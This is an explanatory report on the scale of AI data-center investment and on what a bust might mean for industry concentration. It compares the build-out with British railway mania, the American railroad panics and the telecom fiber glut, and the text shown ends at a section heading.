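# What infrastructure investment busts imply for concentration in the AI industry

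## How large is the AI build-out, and what would count as a bust?

The AI build-out is the construction, since about 2023, of the data centers, power supplies and specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. British railways in the 1840s and fiber-optic cable in the 1990s also attracted investment ahead of the revenue that was supposed to repay it. Both booms ended in crashes, and many of the assets changed hands. If AI investment also crashes, the most capable models could end up owned by fewer companies, or by different ones.

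The AI industry has four layers. The first is chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which design the processors. The second is data center owners, which sell computing capacity (*compute*) as a cloud service or keep it for themselves. The largest owners, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, are called *hyperscalers*. Younger rivals such as CoreWeave and Nebius, called *neoclouds*, rent out AI chips that they have often borrowed heavily to buy. The third layer is *frontier developers* such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The fourth is applications, the coding tools, chatbots and office software that customers use. Some companies work in several layers, and Alphabet works in all four.

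### What the companies are spending

Most of the money passes through the second layer, as capital expenditure, or *capex*: spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. When the four hyperscalers reported their results at the end of October 2026, they expected to spend $720–740 billion between them in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the guidance: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In January the equivalent total, with an estimate standing in for Microsoft, was a little over $640 billion. (Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its number may not cover quite the same twelve months as the others.)

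These totals are a rough guide to AI investment. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that hyperscaler capex includes spending unrelated to AI, which makes its level hard to interpret, and that the companies increasingly lease data centers as well as building them. Wider definitions give bigger numbers. FactSet, a financial data company, put hyperscaler spending for 2026 near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that adding a fifth company, Oracle, also takes the total above $800 billion. That would be roughly double the five companies' spending in 2025, and more than the cash their operations bring in.

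### How that compares with earlier booms

Dollar totals mean little across two centuries, so historians usually measure investment as a share of the economy. For the present boom, that share depends heavily on which spending is counted. The four hyperscalers' planned spending comes to a little over 2% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, but some of that money goes to other countries and some has nothing to do with AI. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) arrived at a much lower figure of about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure together came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

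Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts only investment inside the United States and, for computers, only spending above the earlier trend. The date also matters. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four hyperscalers spent over 50% more in the third quarter than in the first, so a figure for early 2026 is already on the low side.

The most ambitious comparison with the past is Van Nieuwerburgh's, written for the autumn 2026 conference of the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity. He starts with a 200-megawatt campus, which draws enough power for about 170,000 American homes and costs roughly $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. He then estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at the same price of $41 billion per gigawatt.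 Adding what developers will have spent by then on projects that open later brings his total for 2025–2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

On the same measure, American railroads took 2.24% of GDP from 1870 to 1890, and telecom and fiber took 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The historian Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts the railroad boom of the 1870s at 2–3% of GDP. Some accounts put the early 1870s at nearly 5%, which is hard to reconcile with Ahamed's range, though a few peak years can run well above a twenty-year average.

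Britain in the 1840s is the extreme case. The economic historian B. R. Mitchell estimated that railway construction took 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848.

| Boom | Period | Share of GDP per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1846–1848 | 5.7%, 6.7%, 4.7% | Single years (Mitchell) |
| US railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | Average (EconoTimes, from the Brookings paper) |
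| US electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Average (Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft) |
| US interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | Average (Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft) |
| US telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.10% | Average (EconoTimes, from the Brookings paper) |
| US AI infrastructure | Early 2026 | 0.8% | One quarter, measured (Juniewicz) |
| US AI build-out | 2025–2032 | 3.63% | Average, mostly forecast (Van Nieuwerburgh) |

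The last row deserves less weight than the headlines gave it. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. That omission affects the comparison because about two-thirds of the AI figure is computing equipment, arguably a data center's closest equivalent to rolling stock. The estimates have also been revised quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft put the AI build-out at 2.8% of GDP and telecom at 0.8%, and by September both figures were up by more than a quarter.

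Above all, most of the $10.3 trillion has not been spent yet. The claim that AI is a bigger boom than the American railroads holds only if spending keeps climbing for years, and a bust before 2032 would make it false. We can say with some confidence that AI investment is already of the same order as the telecom boom, is growing much faster than the economy, and has not come near what Britain put into railways in 1847.

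### Share prices, investment and failures

People use the word "bust" for at least three events. Share prices can fall, which makes a company's owners poorer on paper. Companies can cut investment, ordering fewer chips and starting fewer buildings. Companies can also fail, which means they cannot pay their debts and a court or their creditors decide what happens next. One of these events often leads to another, but the order varies and the delay can be long.

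In the British railway boom, construction peaked as a share of GDP in 1847, two years after share prices began to fall. The best-known index of railway shares stood at 167.9 in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% by the end of 1849. Construction kept rising for most of that time because companies went on building lines they had already promised. In 1846, investors were already losing money while the building boom continued, so neither share prices nor construction alone would have shown both. Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* links the expansion to a large loss of shareholder value.

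In this report, a *correction* is a fall in AI capital expenditure, or in the finance for it, to well below what companies had planned. A fall in share prices alone does not count, although stock-market reporters call any drop of 10% or more from a recent high a correction. Company failures alone do not count either, since a neocloud could go bankrupt in a year when total spending rose. An *infrastructure bust* is a correction in which investment falls sharply because companies have built or promised more than revenue could support.

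The cause of a drop in spending matters to the owners of existing data centers. If state governments stopped approving new data centers and spending dropped by a third, that would be a correction, but demand for compute might be as strong as ever, and the owners could raise their prices. In a bust, they would be short of customers.

Cancelled projects are a poor signal of a bust. In his central case, Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that developers will never complete 227 gigawatts of planned American capacity, over 40% of the pipeline he models, and the boom is still larger than any earlier American boom in the table.

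By this definition, the events of autumn 2026 were a fall in share prices. Chip stocks fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The worst day was November 5, just after the midterm elections. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the selling to votes to limit data centers. During trading that day, the main index of chip stocks was down by as much as 11.2%, Nvidia by 9% and CoreWeave by 12% (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and construction. UBS analysts thought that pauses in building could put around 30% of the data center capacity expected in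 2028 at risk.

Prices then recovered somewhat and fell again. On December 4 the chip index dropped 6.4%, a day after passing 10,000 points (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). Nvidia lost 7.36% as investors asked whether AI revenue could cover the cost of the infrastructure (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, ended that day at 26,887. It had stood at about 31,037 in early October (market data printed with Tiarsmith, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, 2026). The fall of about 13% was painful but much smaller than the fall in British railway shares.

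On the evidence so far, investment has not fallen. The four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a record and 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance slipped slightly in October because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, which it attributed to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly", and Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely that year. Customers were still buying, too. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

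There are two reasons for caution. First, the companies gave this guidance before the sell-off of November 5 and will not report again until early 2027, so the latest spending figures predate the worst of the fall in share prices. Second, the definition of a correction covers finance as well as spending, and on November 5 the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high. That shows lenders growing nervous about one heavily indebted company, not a general withdrawal of credit, but a correction that began among the industry's weaker companies would probably show up here first. The largest companies would probably be slower to cut spending. At the end of September Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, and commitments on that scale could keep construction going after enthusiasm has faded, much as they did for the railways.

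### What it means for an industry to concentrate

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, capacity or capability. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100.

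In a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the second firm buys the fourth, the shares become 40, 40 and 20 percent, and the index rises to 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 = 3,600. The increase from a merger is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 30 × 10 = 600.

The index can rise without a merger. If the fourth firm closes and its customers spread across the other three in proportion to their size, the index comes to about 3,580, almost the same as after the purchase. If all the customers go to the market leader, it reaches 3,800. Concentration after a crash therefore depends a good deal on who picks up the customers and the equipment, which can't be learned by counting bankruptcies.

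Market shares also have to refer to a specific market, because concentration can rise in one layer of the AI industry while it falls in another. If several neoclouds failed and a hyperscaler bought their data centers, the cloud layer would become more concentrated. If the same crash made compute cheap, new companies might find it easier to build applications, and that layer could become less concentrated. Concentration among frontier developers, which sit between these two layers, might rise or fall depending on whether they could still raise money and rent chips. A single HHI for "AI" would average these changes into a number with little meaning.

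The index also misses control without ownership. In the four-firm example, the largest firm might lend the smallest the money for its chips, hold a big stake in it and supply all of its compute. There would still be four firms on paper, and the HHI would still be 3,000. But if the lender can decide what the borrower builds and whom it sells to, the market works as though it had three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20, which would give an HHI of 3,800.

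Ties of this kind already exist between the layers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and its accounts show that its investments in OpenAI added about $0.2 billion to net income in the September quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Frontier developers also rely on hyperscalers' credit. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, as Van Nieuwerburgh noted in his March draft, and could not support infrastructure finance on this scale alone, so they get their compute through hyperscalers, which lenders consider creditworthy. These ties don't prove that a hyperscaler controls a developer. A minority stake may carry few votes, and a developer with several suppliers can play them off against one another. The terms of these ties matter most when a developer runs short of cash and has to renegotiate them.

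Ownership can also spread to more investors without changing who controls the facilities. Meta holds only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Outside investors hold the rest, but Meta will lease the facilities when they open in 2028 and 2029. Measured by number of owners, the cloud layer would look less concentrated, even though the same company would be using the chips.

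## Did the railway busts leave fewer companies in control?

Railway crashes had different results in Britain and the United States. Britain had more railway companies after the crash of the 1840s than before it, and passengers had more routes to choose from. In the United States, after the panic of 1893, seven groups came to control about two-thirds of the railroad network by 1906. The crashes were only part of the cause in either country. British companies had begun merging before share prices fell, and American companies had an extra reason to merge once the Supreme Court outlawed their price agreements.

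### The British mania, step by step

A British railway began with a group of promoters, a proposed route and an advertisement for investors. The promoters then needed an act of Parliament, mainly to force landowners along the route to sell. In 1843 just over 40 companies ran the network, averaging 36 miles of track each. Harvests were good, traffic was growing and the established companies were raising their dividends, so promoters of new lines had little trouble finding investors.

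Parliament could have limited the number of lines. In 1844 a Railway Board looked at all the proposals together and tried to ration them with a national network in mind. But Parliament ignored more than a third of the board's recommendations, and the board ceased to exist in July 1845. After that, Parliament was more likely to judge each line in isolation, even where two would serve the same towns. That autumn, the promoters of an estimated 1,263 railways tried to meet the November 30 deadline for the next session.

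Parliament approved 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, so the largest batch of approvals came after the crash had started. By 1850, annual approvals had fallen to eight miles.

Investors usually paid for railway shares in installments. They put down a deposit, and the company later issued "calls" for the rest as it needed money to build. Someone who bought a share at the top of the market in 1845 might still have been paying for it in 1847, when it was worth far less. Railway investment that year came to about £44 million, close to the national government's budget of about £50 million.

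By April 1850, share prices had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends fell from 7% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had once traded at £120. At the end of 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted that the company would pay any dividend.

Even in 1850, railway investment was higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko argues that the companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return looked better than abandoning it for nothing. Sunk costs, which a company cannot recover, have no bearing on whether the next pound is worth spending, so the last few miles of a railway are often worth laying even if the whole line was a mistake.

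### More routes, but not as many more rivals

Campbell and Turner, of Queen's University Belfast, measured how all this construction affected competition. They took the stations and lines listed in *Bradshaw's*, the national railway timetable, for 1843 and 1850, and calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations. Then they removed each segment of line (the track between two neighboring stations) in turn and recalculated the routes without it. A segment had a monopoly if passengers had no other way of making the journeys that used it. Otherwise, a shorter detour indicated stronger competition.

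Removing the segment between Blisworth and Roade, on the London and Birmingham line, would have made 40 of the 72 possible journeys between nine major stations impossible in 1843. Removing the segment between Sawley and Long Eaton would have left all 72 possible but made 16 of them longer, typically by 20 miles.

In 1843, 67% of railway segments had no substitute. By 1850 the share had fallen to 29%, and to 18% for lines already open in 1843. Where passengers had an alternative, the median detour shrank from 22% of the original distance to 6%. Long-distance travelers gained most. Local passengers still had no real choice, because for journeys of under ten miles the best alternative in 1850 was about ten times as long as the direct route.

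However, the same company may own both a line and the alternative to it, in which case the two don't compete. When Campbell and Turner counted only alternatives owned by other companies, the established railways still had a monopoly on 66% of their routes in 1850, down from 85% in 1843. This fall is much smaller than the one in the headline result because much of the new choice was between two lines with the same owner.

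| British railways | 1843 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 44 | 62 |
| Average mileage of the established companies | 36 | 153 |
| Line segments with no substitute | 67% | 29% |
| Established companies' routes facing no competing line of any kind | 72% | 32% |
| Established companies' routes facing no competing company | 85% | 66% |
| Share of mileage held by the five largest companies | 35% | About 35% |
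| Profit per mile of the established companies (where accounts are available) | £1,811 | £1,231 |

The number of companies rose from 44 in 1843 to 62 in 1850. Mergers reduced the original 44 to 25, but 37 new ones had opened by 1850. By a rough calculation from the mileages that Campbell and Turner list, the five largest companies had 35% of the track in 1843 and about the same share in 1850, assuming that none of the newcomers was among the top five. The HHI, measured on mileage, fell from about 440 to about 400.

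Those very low scores are misleading, as industry-wide indexes often are, because no railway served the whole country. A merchant sending goods from Southampton to London could not use the sixty-odd companies that operated elsewhere, so that merchant's market might contain one railway or three.

### Why the companies merged and kept expanding

In 1843, the London and South Western Railway was the only company with a route between London and Southampton. By 1850, passengers could take the Great Western to Basingstoke and use the South Western only for the last 32 miles, a journey about eight miles longer than the direct 80. They could also avoid the South Western altogether by traveling 133 miles on the Brighton company's lines. Each rival had built short extensions that could draw traffic onto its own main lines.

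Campbell and Turner compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone held back. The railways as a group might have earned more if nobody had expanded. But a company that held back alone would have lost traffic to its rivals, so each one built. An AI company that fears losing customers to a competitor with more compute faces a similar choice.

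To test the idea, Campbell and Turner estimated how much competition the established companies would have faced in 1850 without mergers or expansion. The average company would have had no outside competition on 46% of its routes. Mergers alone would have raised that to 55%, and with both mergers and expansion the actual figure was 66%. The companies that would have been most exposed to competition expanded most, and in 1850 larger networks earned better returns on capital than smaller ones.

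The test relies on the strong assumption that somebody else would have built every one of the new lines if the established companies had not. Some of these lines were so unprofitable that it is hard to believe a newcomer would have paid for them. The York and North Midland, in which Brontë had invested, earned about 10% on its older network in 1850 but made a slight loss on the lines it had added during the mania. The result on size also relies on profit figures for only 17 companies, and the largest companies may have started with the best routes. Still, companies did fear rivals. *The Economist* wrote in 1848 that they had undertaken few of the new lines for their own merits.

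Mergers served the same purpose, and companies were merging before the crash. The Midland Counties and the Birmingham and Derby ended a damaging price war by merging in 1844. That September, while share prices were still rising, the *Railway Times* predicted that two competing companies would not ruin themselves with low fares for the public's benefit but "would of course coalesce at their expense." The London and North Western was formed in 1846 from the lines linking London, Birmingham, Manchester and Liverpool, and by the end of 1850 it had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England.

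Some companies expanded by promising a smaller railway's shareholders a fixed dividend in return for the long-term use of their line. The larger company kept anything the line earned above the dividend, but if the line earned less, as many did in the downturn, it had to make up the shortfall from the rest of its business. It could therefore grow without paying for a line up front, but it owed the same dividend when traffic fell.

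### Parliament gives up on competition

The extra competition did not last. In 1872 a joint committee of Parliament reported on railway mergers, and The Spectator's *The Railway Amalgamation Report* summarized its findings. Railways had outcompeted the roads and bought 1,544 of the country's 4,000 miles of canal. Competition among railways had almost no effect on charges, and the companies sooner or later replaced it with an open or secret agreement wherever it looked serious. Only ships still competed with them on price, mainly for coal and other heavy goods along the coast. The magazine wanted the state to buy the railways, so it had reason to emphasize their monopoly, but it was reporting a parliamentary committee's conclusions.

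Refusing mergers had not kept the companies small. In 1853, proposals to create a London and North Western with £60 million of capital and 1,200 miles of track had alarmed an earlier committee. By 1872 the company had nearly £63 million of capital and 1,507 miles of track.

The committee of 1872 therefore advised Parliament to allow large mergers but demand better terms for the public in exchange. It had little faith in limits on dividends, because a company that had reached its limit would waste the surplus and stop trying to attract traffic. It preferred to have a three-person tribunal enforce the rules and settle disputes. It also wanted to let local authorities build branch lines that the companies refused to build.

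Parliament did not follow the advice on mergers for long. In June 1873 another joint committee rejected, without giving reasons, a merger of the London and North Western with the Lancashire and Yorkshire, the first of the large mergers then proposed. The Spectator reported a belief that the members feared such mergers would lead to nationalization.

Campbell and Turner cite an estimate by the accounting historians Arnold and McCartney that the five largest companies' share of the British railway industry changed little between 1844 and 1912. Yet the railways faced neither strong competition nor effective regulation before the First World War, according to Leunig, Crafts and Mulatu in *Which Was the Best-Managed Railroad in Britain a Century Ago?* They found that most of the companies controlled their costs badly.

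Limited competition did not make shareholders rich either. *How good was the profitability of British railways, 1870–1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2010) estimates that the major companies generally earned less than their cost of capital after the mid-1870s. An industry can have dozens of companies, little competition and poor profits at once, so the number of companies left after a bust doesn't measure how much they compete or how profitable they are.

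### The American panics

American railroads depended much more on debt than British ones. By the end of the Civil War in 1865, they were raising most of their capital by selling bonds, according to *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* (Lubben, 2004). When traffic disappointed, British railways cut their dividends, which made shareholders poorer but could leave managers in their jobs. An American railroad that missed a bond payment was in default and its creditors could go to court, so losses there often changed who was in charge. The heavily indebted neoclouds differ from the hyperscalers in a similar way.

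In September 1873 the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railroad failed. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, 89 railroads defaulted on their bonds, and the economy stayed depressed for most of the decade. The next great panic began in early 1893 with the failure of the Philadelphia and Reading. The Erie, the Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe had also failed by the end of the year. By June 1894, 126 railroads holding about a quarter of the industry's capital had collapsed. Daggett (1908), in *Railroad Reorganization*, counted 40,503 miles of railroad sold at foreclosure between 1894 and 1898.

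Most of these railroads kept running. In a *receivership*, a court appointed someone to operate the railroad while its creditors negotiated. The creditors usually exchanged their old bonds for new securities with lower fixed payments, and the company then left receivership. Investors lost a great deal of money, but a bankrupt railroad rarely stopped competing for traffic.

A bankrupt railroad could become a fiercer competitor. Charles Francis Adams, a railroad regulator who later ran the Union Pacific, observed that after 1873 the bankrupt lines no longer had to earn enough to pay their bondholders. They could take "business at any price," and the solvent lines had to match their prices. Anyone who wanted to remove a rival had to buy it, because bankruptcy did not stop it from competing.

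Price wars were severe in any case. The Baltimore and Ohio completed its line to Chicago in 1874, and by 1880 five independent routes linked the city to the East Coast. According to Daggett, the rate for carrying 100 pounds of grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875 and 20 cents in May 1876. It was 12½ cents in October 1881, during another price war. For a few weeks in 1876, a first-class passenger could go from New York to Chicago for $13.

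The railroads responded to the price wars of the 1870s by forming cartels. Some cartels only fixed prices, while others were *pools*, in which competing companies divided traffic or profits. State governments mostly approved. The Massachusetts railroad commissioners called 1877 the "Pooling" year and encouraged the companies to make formal agreements. Cartels tended to break down, but while they lasted, they allowed many separate companies to survive.

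### What J.P. Morgan changed

After 1893, bankers reorganized many of the failed railroads, and J.P. Morgan was the most important of them. He typically began by reducing a railroad's annual payments to a level it could afford. He then put its shares into a *voting trust*, in which shareholders hand over their votes to trustees for a number of years, so that he kept control after the receivership ended. When the trust expired, his representatives usually stayed on the board. Finally, he encouraged a "community of interest" among railroads that might otherwise have undercut one another's prices.

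Railroad reorganizations were much better at giving bankers control than at making weak railroads sound. Lubben studied a sample of the largest American railroads at the turn of the century, about half of which had gone through a receivership between 1890 and America's entry into the First World War. Those railroads were more than two and a half times as likely as the rest to fail after the war, and Morgan's involvement made little difference. Part of the gap may come from poor routes that no banker could have fixed. Lubben also blames the procedure, which could modestly change a railroad's debts but could not force unwilling creditors to accept a deep cut.

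By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's 228,000 miles of railroad and 85% of railroad earnings, according to *Consolidations*, a short unsigned history that gives no source for its figures. The Vanderbilt lines dominated the region between New York and Chicago, and the Pennsylvania dominated the routes west from Philadelphia and Baltimore. Morgan had the Southeast, James J. Hill the Northwest, and E. H. Harriman the central and southern routes to the Pacific. The Gould lines and the Rock Island shared the Mississippi Valley.

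If those figures are right, the seven groups alone would contribute at least 1,000 points to an HHI based on earnings, and more if they were unequal in size. In that calculation each group is a separate competitor, although the groups shared directors and had informal alliances. Because the groups were largely regional, a shipper in Montana or Georgia often had far fewer than seven to choose from.

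### Did the busts cause the mergers?

The panic of 1893 cannot fully explain why control of the railroads became concentrated. Railroads failed, bankers took them over, and a few years later far fewer groups controlled the industry. But the panic of 1873 was also severe, and it led to cartels rather than to seven controlling groups. Consolidation was also already the main trend in the 1880s, when Jay Gould built a large system by controlling connecting lines.

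Railroads had a reason to combine in good times and bad. In the 1880s about two-thirds of a railroad's costs were fixed, so it had to pay them whether its trains were full or empty. A railroad with spare room gained by accepting any price above the small extra cost of carrying one more load, so two competing lines could drive each other's prices below what either needed to pay its debts.

*Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer, 1984) illustrates the problem with taxis. Three people want to go to the airport, and each will pay up to $7. Two taxis with room for two passengers each are waiting, and each driver needs $6 to make the trip, whether with one passenger or two. If the drivers compete, they undercut each other until the fare reaches $3, when even a full taxi only just covers its cost. One driver gives up. The other can now charge $7, which brings the first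 driver back, and the price cutting starts again. No fare is stable unless the drivers agree on one or go into business together.

Railroads had the same two options, a cartel or a merger, until the law ruled out cartels. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools, and the Sherman Act of 1890 banned combinations "in restraint of trade" across the economy. Railroads fought both acts in court and reworked their cartels to evade them until 1897, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trans-Missouri* that the Sherman Act applied to railroad rate agreements. Mergers remained unchallenged for several more years. Railroads with 25,000 miles of track, about an eighth of the national total, merged in the sixteen months after June 1899.

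The sociologists Dobbin and Dowd looked for these causes in Massachusetts records in *The Market That Antitrust Built* (2000). They followed all 318 railroads founded in the state between 1825 and 1922, of which 167 were bought, and asked what made a railroad more likely to buy another railroad or sell itself in a given year. Before 1897, unprofitable railroads were more likely to sell, and concentration made no difference. From 1897, weak profits no longer predicted a sale, but concentration did. For each 100-point rise in the HHI, a railroad became about 8% more likely to sell and 13% more likely to buy. Profitable companies also became more likely to buy.

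Dobbin and Dowd see bankers' influence in this change. With cartels illegal, a large railroad could have bankrupted its small rivals with low prices and bought what was left. But bankers held shares in many of those small railroads and did not want them ruined. In the early 1890s Morgan had already warned railroads that the leading banks would not finance lines built to compete with existing ones. The mergers after 1897 look more like friendly purchases than purchases of railroads ruined by price wars, since failing railroads were no more likely than healthy ones to sell.

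The study is less helpful on busts. Dobbin and Dowd found that railroads were more likely to sell when the state's economy was weak, which fits the idea that downturns cause consolidation. But they had to estimate the size of the economy for years without measurements, and estimates that smooth over the gaps may miss a sudden panic. The state's output also grew over the century, so the result may partly reflect a difference between early and late years. The ruling of 1897 did not set off a rush of mergers in Massachusetts either. At the average level of concentration, it had no measurable effect on sales, and purchases became less common. The ruling seems to have had more effect on which railroads merged than on how many did.

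The legal scholar Smythe, in a 2005 article on the Supreme Court and the trusts, doubts that the rulings caused the national merger wave. Nothing in them suggested that a merger would be safer than a price agreement. The wave had begun by about 1895, before *Trans-Missouri*, and Smythe found no newspaper or journal of the time that directly attributed it to that ruling or to *Joint Traffic*, a similar ruling in 1898. Bittlingmayer's one piece of contemporary evidence is an editorial in the trade journal *Iron Age*, which predicted that a later ruling on pipe makers would drive manufacturers "to actual consolidation." One journal's prediction about manufacturers is thin support for a claim about railroads.

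The evidence best fits a combination of causes. High fixed costs gave railroads a lasting reason to stop competing, and the ban on cartels made merger a more attractive way to do that, though how much more is uncertain. The panic of 1893 mainly affected who gained control, because it left courts and creditors in charge of a large part of the industry just as the legal alternatives to merger were disappearing. Without the panic, the railroads would probably still have consolidated, but more slowly and with less power going to Morgan.

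Britain's railways had similar costs and a worse investment boom, but British companies kept making agreements with one another, and Parliament could block mergers in advance. Britain ended up with much the same lack of competition, with more separate companies.

### How long regulation took

The American government was slow to control railroad mergers or prices. The first Supreme Court case on a railroad merger under the Sherman Act was *Northern Securities* in 1904. Shareholders had put 76% of the Great Northern and 96% of the Northern Pacific, which competed in the Northwest, into a single holding company. A divided Court ruled this illegal. Two years later Hill still dominated the region's railroads, so blocking the holding company had not restored much competition.

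Federal regulation of railroad rates took nineteen years to become effective. The act of 1887 required rates to be "reasonable and just" and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce this, but railroads won 15 of the first 16 rate cases to reach the Supreme Court. In 1897 the Court held that the commission had no power to set future rates. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a shipper complained, and in 1910 Congress also let it suspend proposed increases. By then the seven groups had already formed. From 1897 to 1906, American railroads could not legally agree on prices with their competitors, but they could often buy them and then charge what they liked.

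## What happened to ownership after the telecom and dot-com crashes?

The telecom and dot-com crashes hit different layers of the internet industry, although they happened at about the same time and people often treat them as one event. In *Technology manias* (2008), Odlyzko estimated real investment at about $150 billion in the American telecom bubble and $10–20 billion in the dot-coms, whose losses were mostly in share prices.

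After the telecom crash, a few buyers bought the long-distance fiber networks, but the long-distance market stayed less concentrated than it had been in 1990. Local telephone service ended up with fewer competitors. About half of the dot-coms survived, and most of today's dominant internet companies gained that position years after the dot-com crash.

### The traffic forecast

During the boom, telecom executives and their investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in the general public, but after that it doubled only once a year. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (September 2002) traced the claim to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. A software company's paper quoted UUNet's chief scientist for the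 figure in 1997, and the Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. WorldCom later said the number referred to the capacity of its own network, which is not a measure of traffic.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles every year.

Forecasters also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Private data lines used about 45% and were growing by roughly 40% a year, while voice calls used another 45% and were growing by roughly 10%. With each kind of traffic growing at its own rate, total demand would have quadrupled by the end of 2001, which is about what happened.

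Capacity grew far more. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), Odlyzko estimated that companies increased the miles of long-distance fiber fivefold in those four years. Better equipment also let each strand carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold.

A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed that traffic would double each year. According to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), its mistake was to think that rivals would struggle to get the special fiber, ships and permits. Rivals who believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days got all three and built competing cables. A cautious AI company could run into the same problem if its competitors build for a much larger market than it expects.

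### Why so much fiber stayed dark

Most of the cost of a fiber route comes from securing the land and digging the trench. Extra strands are cheap while the trench is open, so companies buried far more than they needed, often with empty conduits alongside for later use. Fiber is "dark" until somebody attaches lasers and switches to its ends, an additional expense that companies can put off until they have customers.

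Each company also wanted its own route. In Washington, D.C., so many of them dug up the same streets that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches, Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Level 3, one of the new builders, spent about $110 million a week at its peak, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). The industry borrowed much of its money. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put telecom companies' debts at $650 billion and their spending on fiber at more than $90 billion in four years.

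Dreazen cited an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 2.7% of the country's fiber was in use in 2002. The investment bank Merrill Lynch had estimated 2.6%. These figures are less precise than they look, because nobody had a complete record of the fiber underground. They also exaggerate the waste, since companies had always meant to leave many strands unused for years.

Falling prices are better evidence of a glut. Noam (2006) reports in *Fundamental instability* that circuit prices fell by 50–70% a year from 1998 to 2003, which would leave a circuit at 0.2–3% of its original price after five years. Capital investment by network companies dropped by half.

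The fiber surplus lasted for years. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described a bust lasting most of a decade, during which companies laid comparatively little new fiber. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles, the most since 2000, although much of the old fiber was still unused. Odlyzko's impression is that carriers never used a lot of the fiber from around 2000 because better types came on the market. Some carriers pulled the new fiber through the old empty conduits, so the conduits kept their value better than the old fiber did.

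### How many networks were there?

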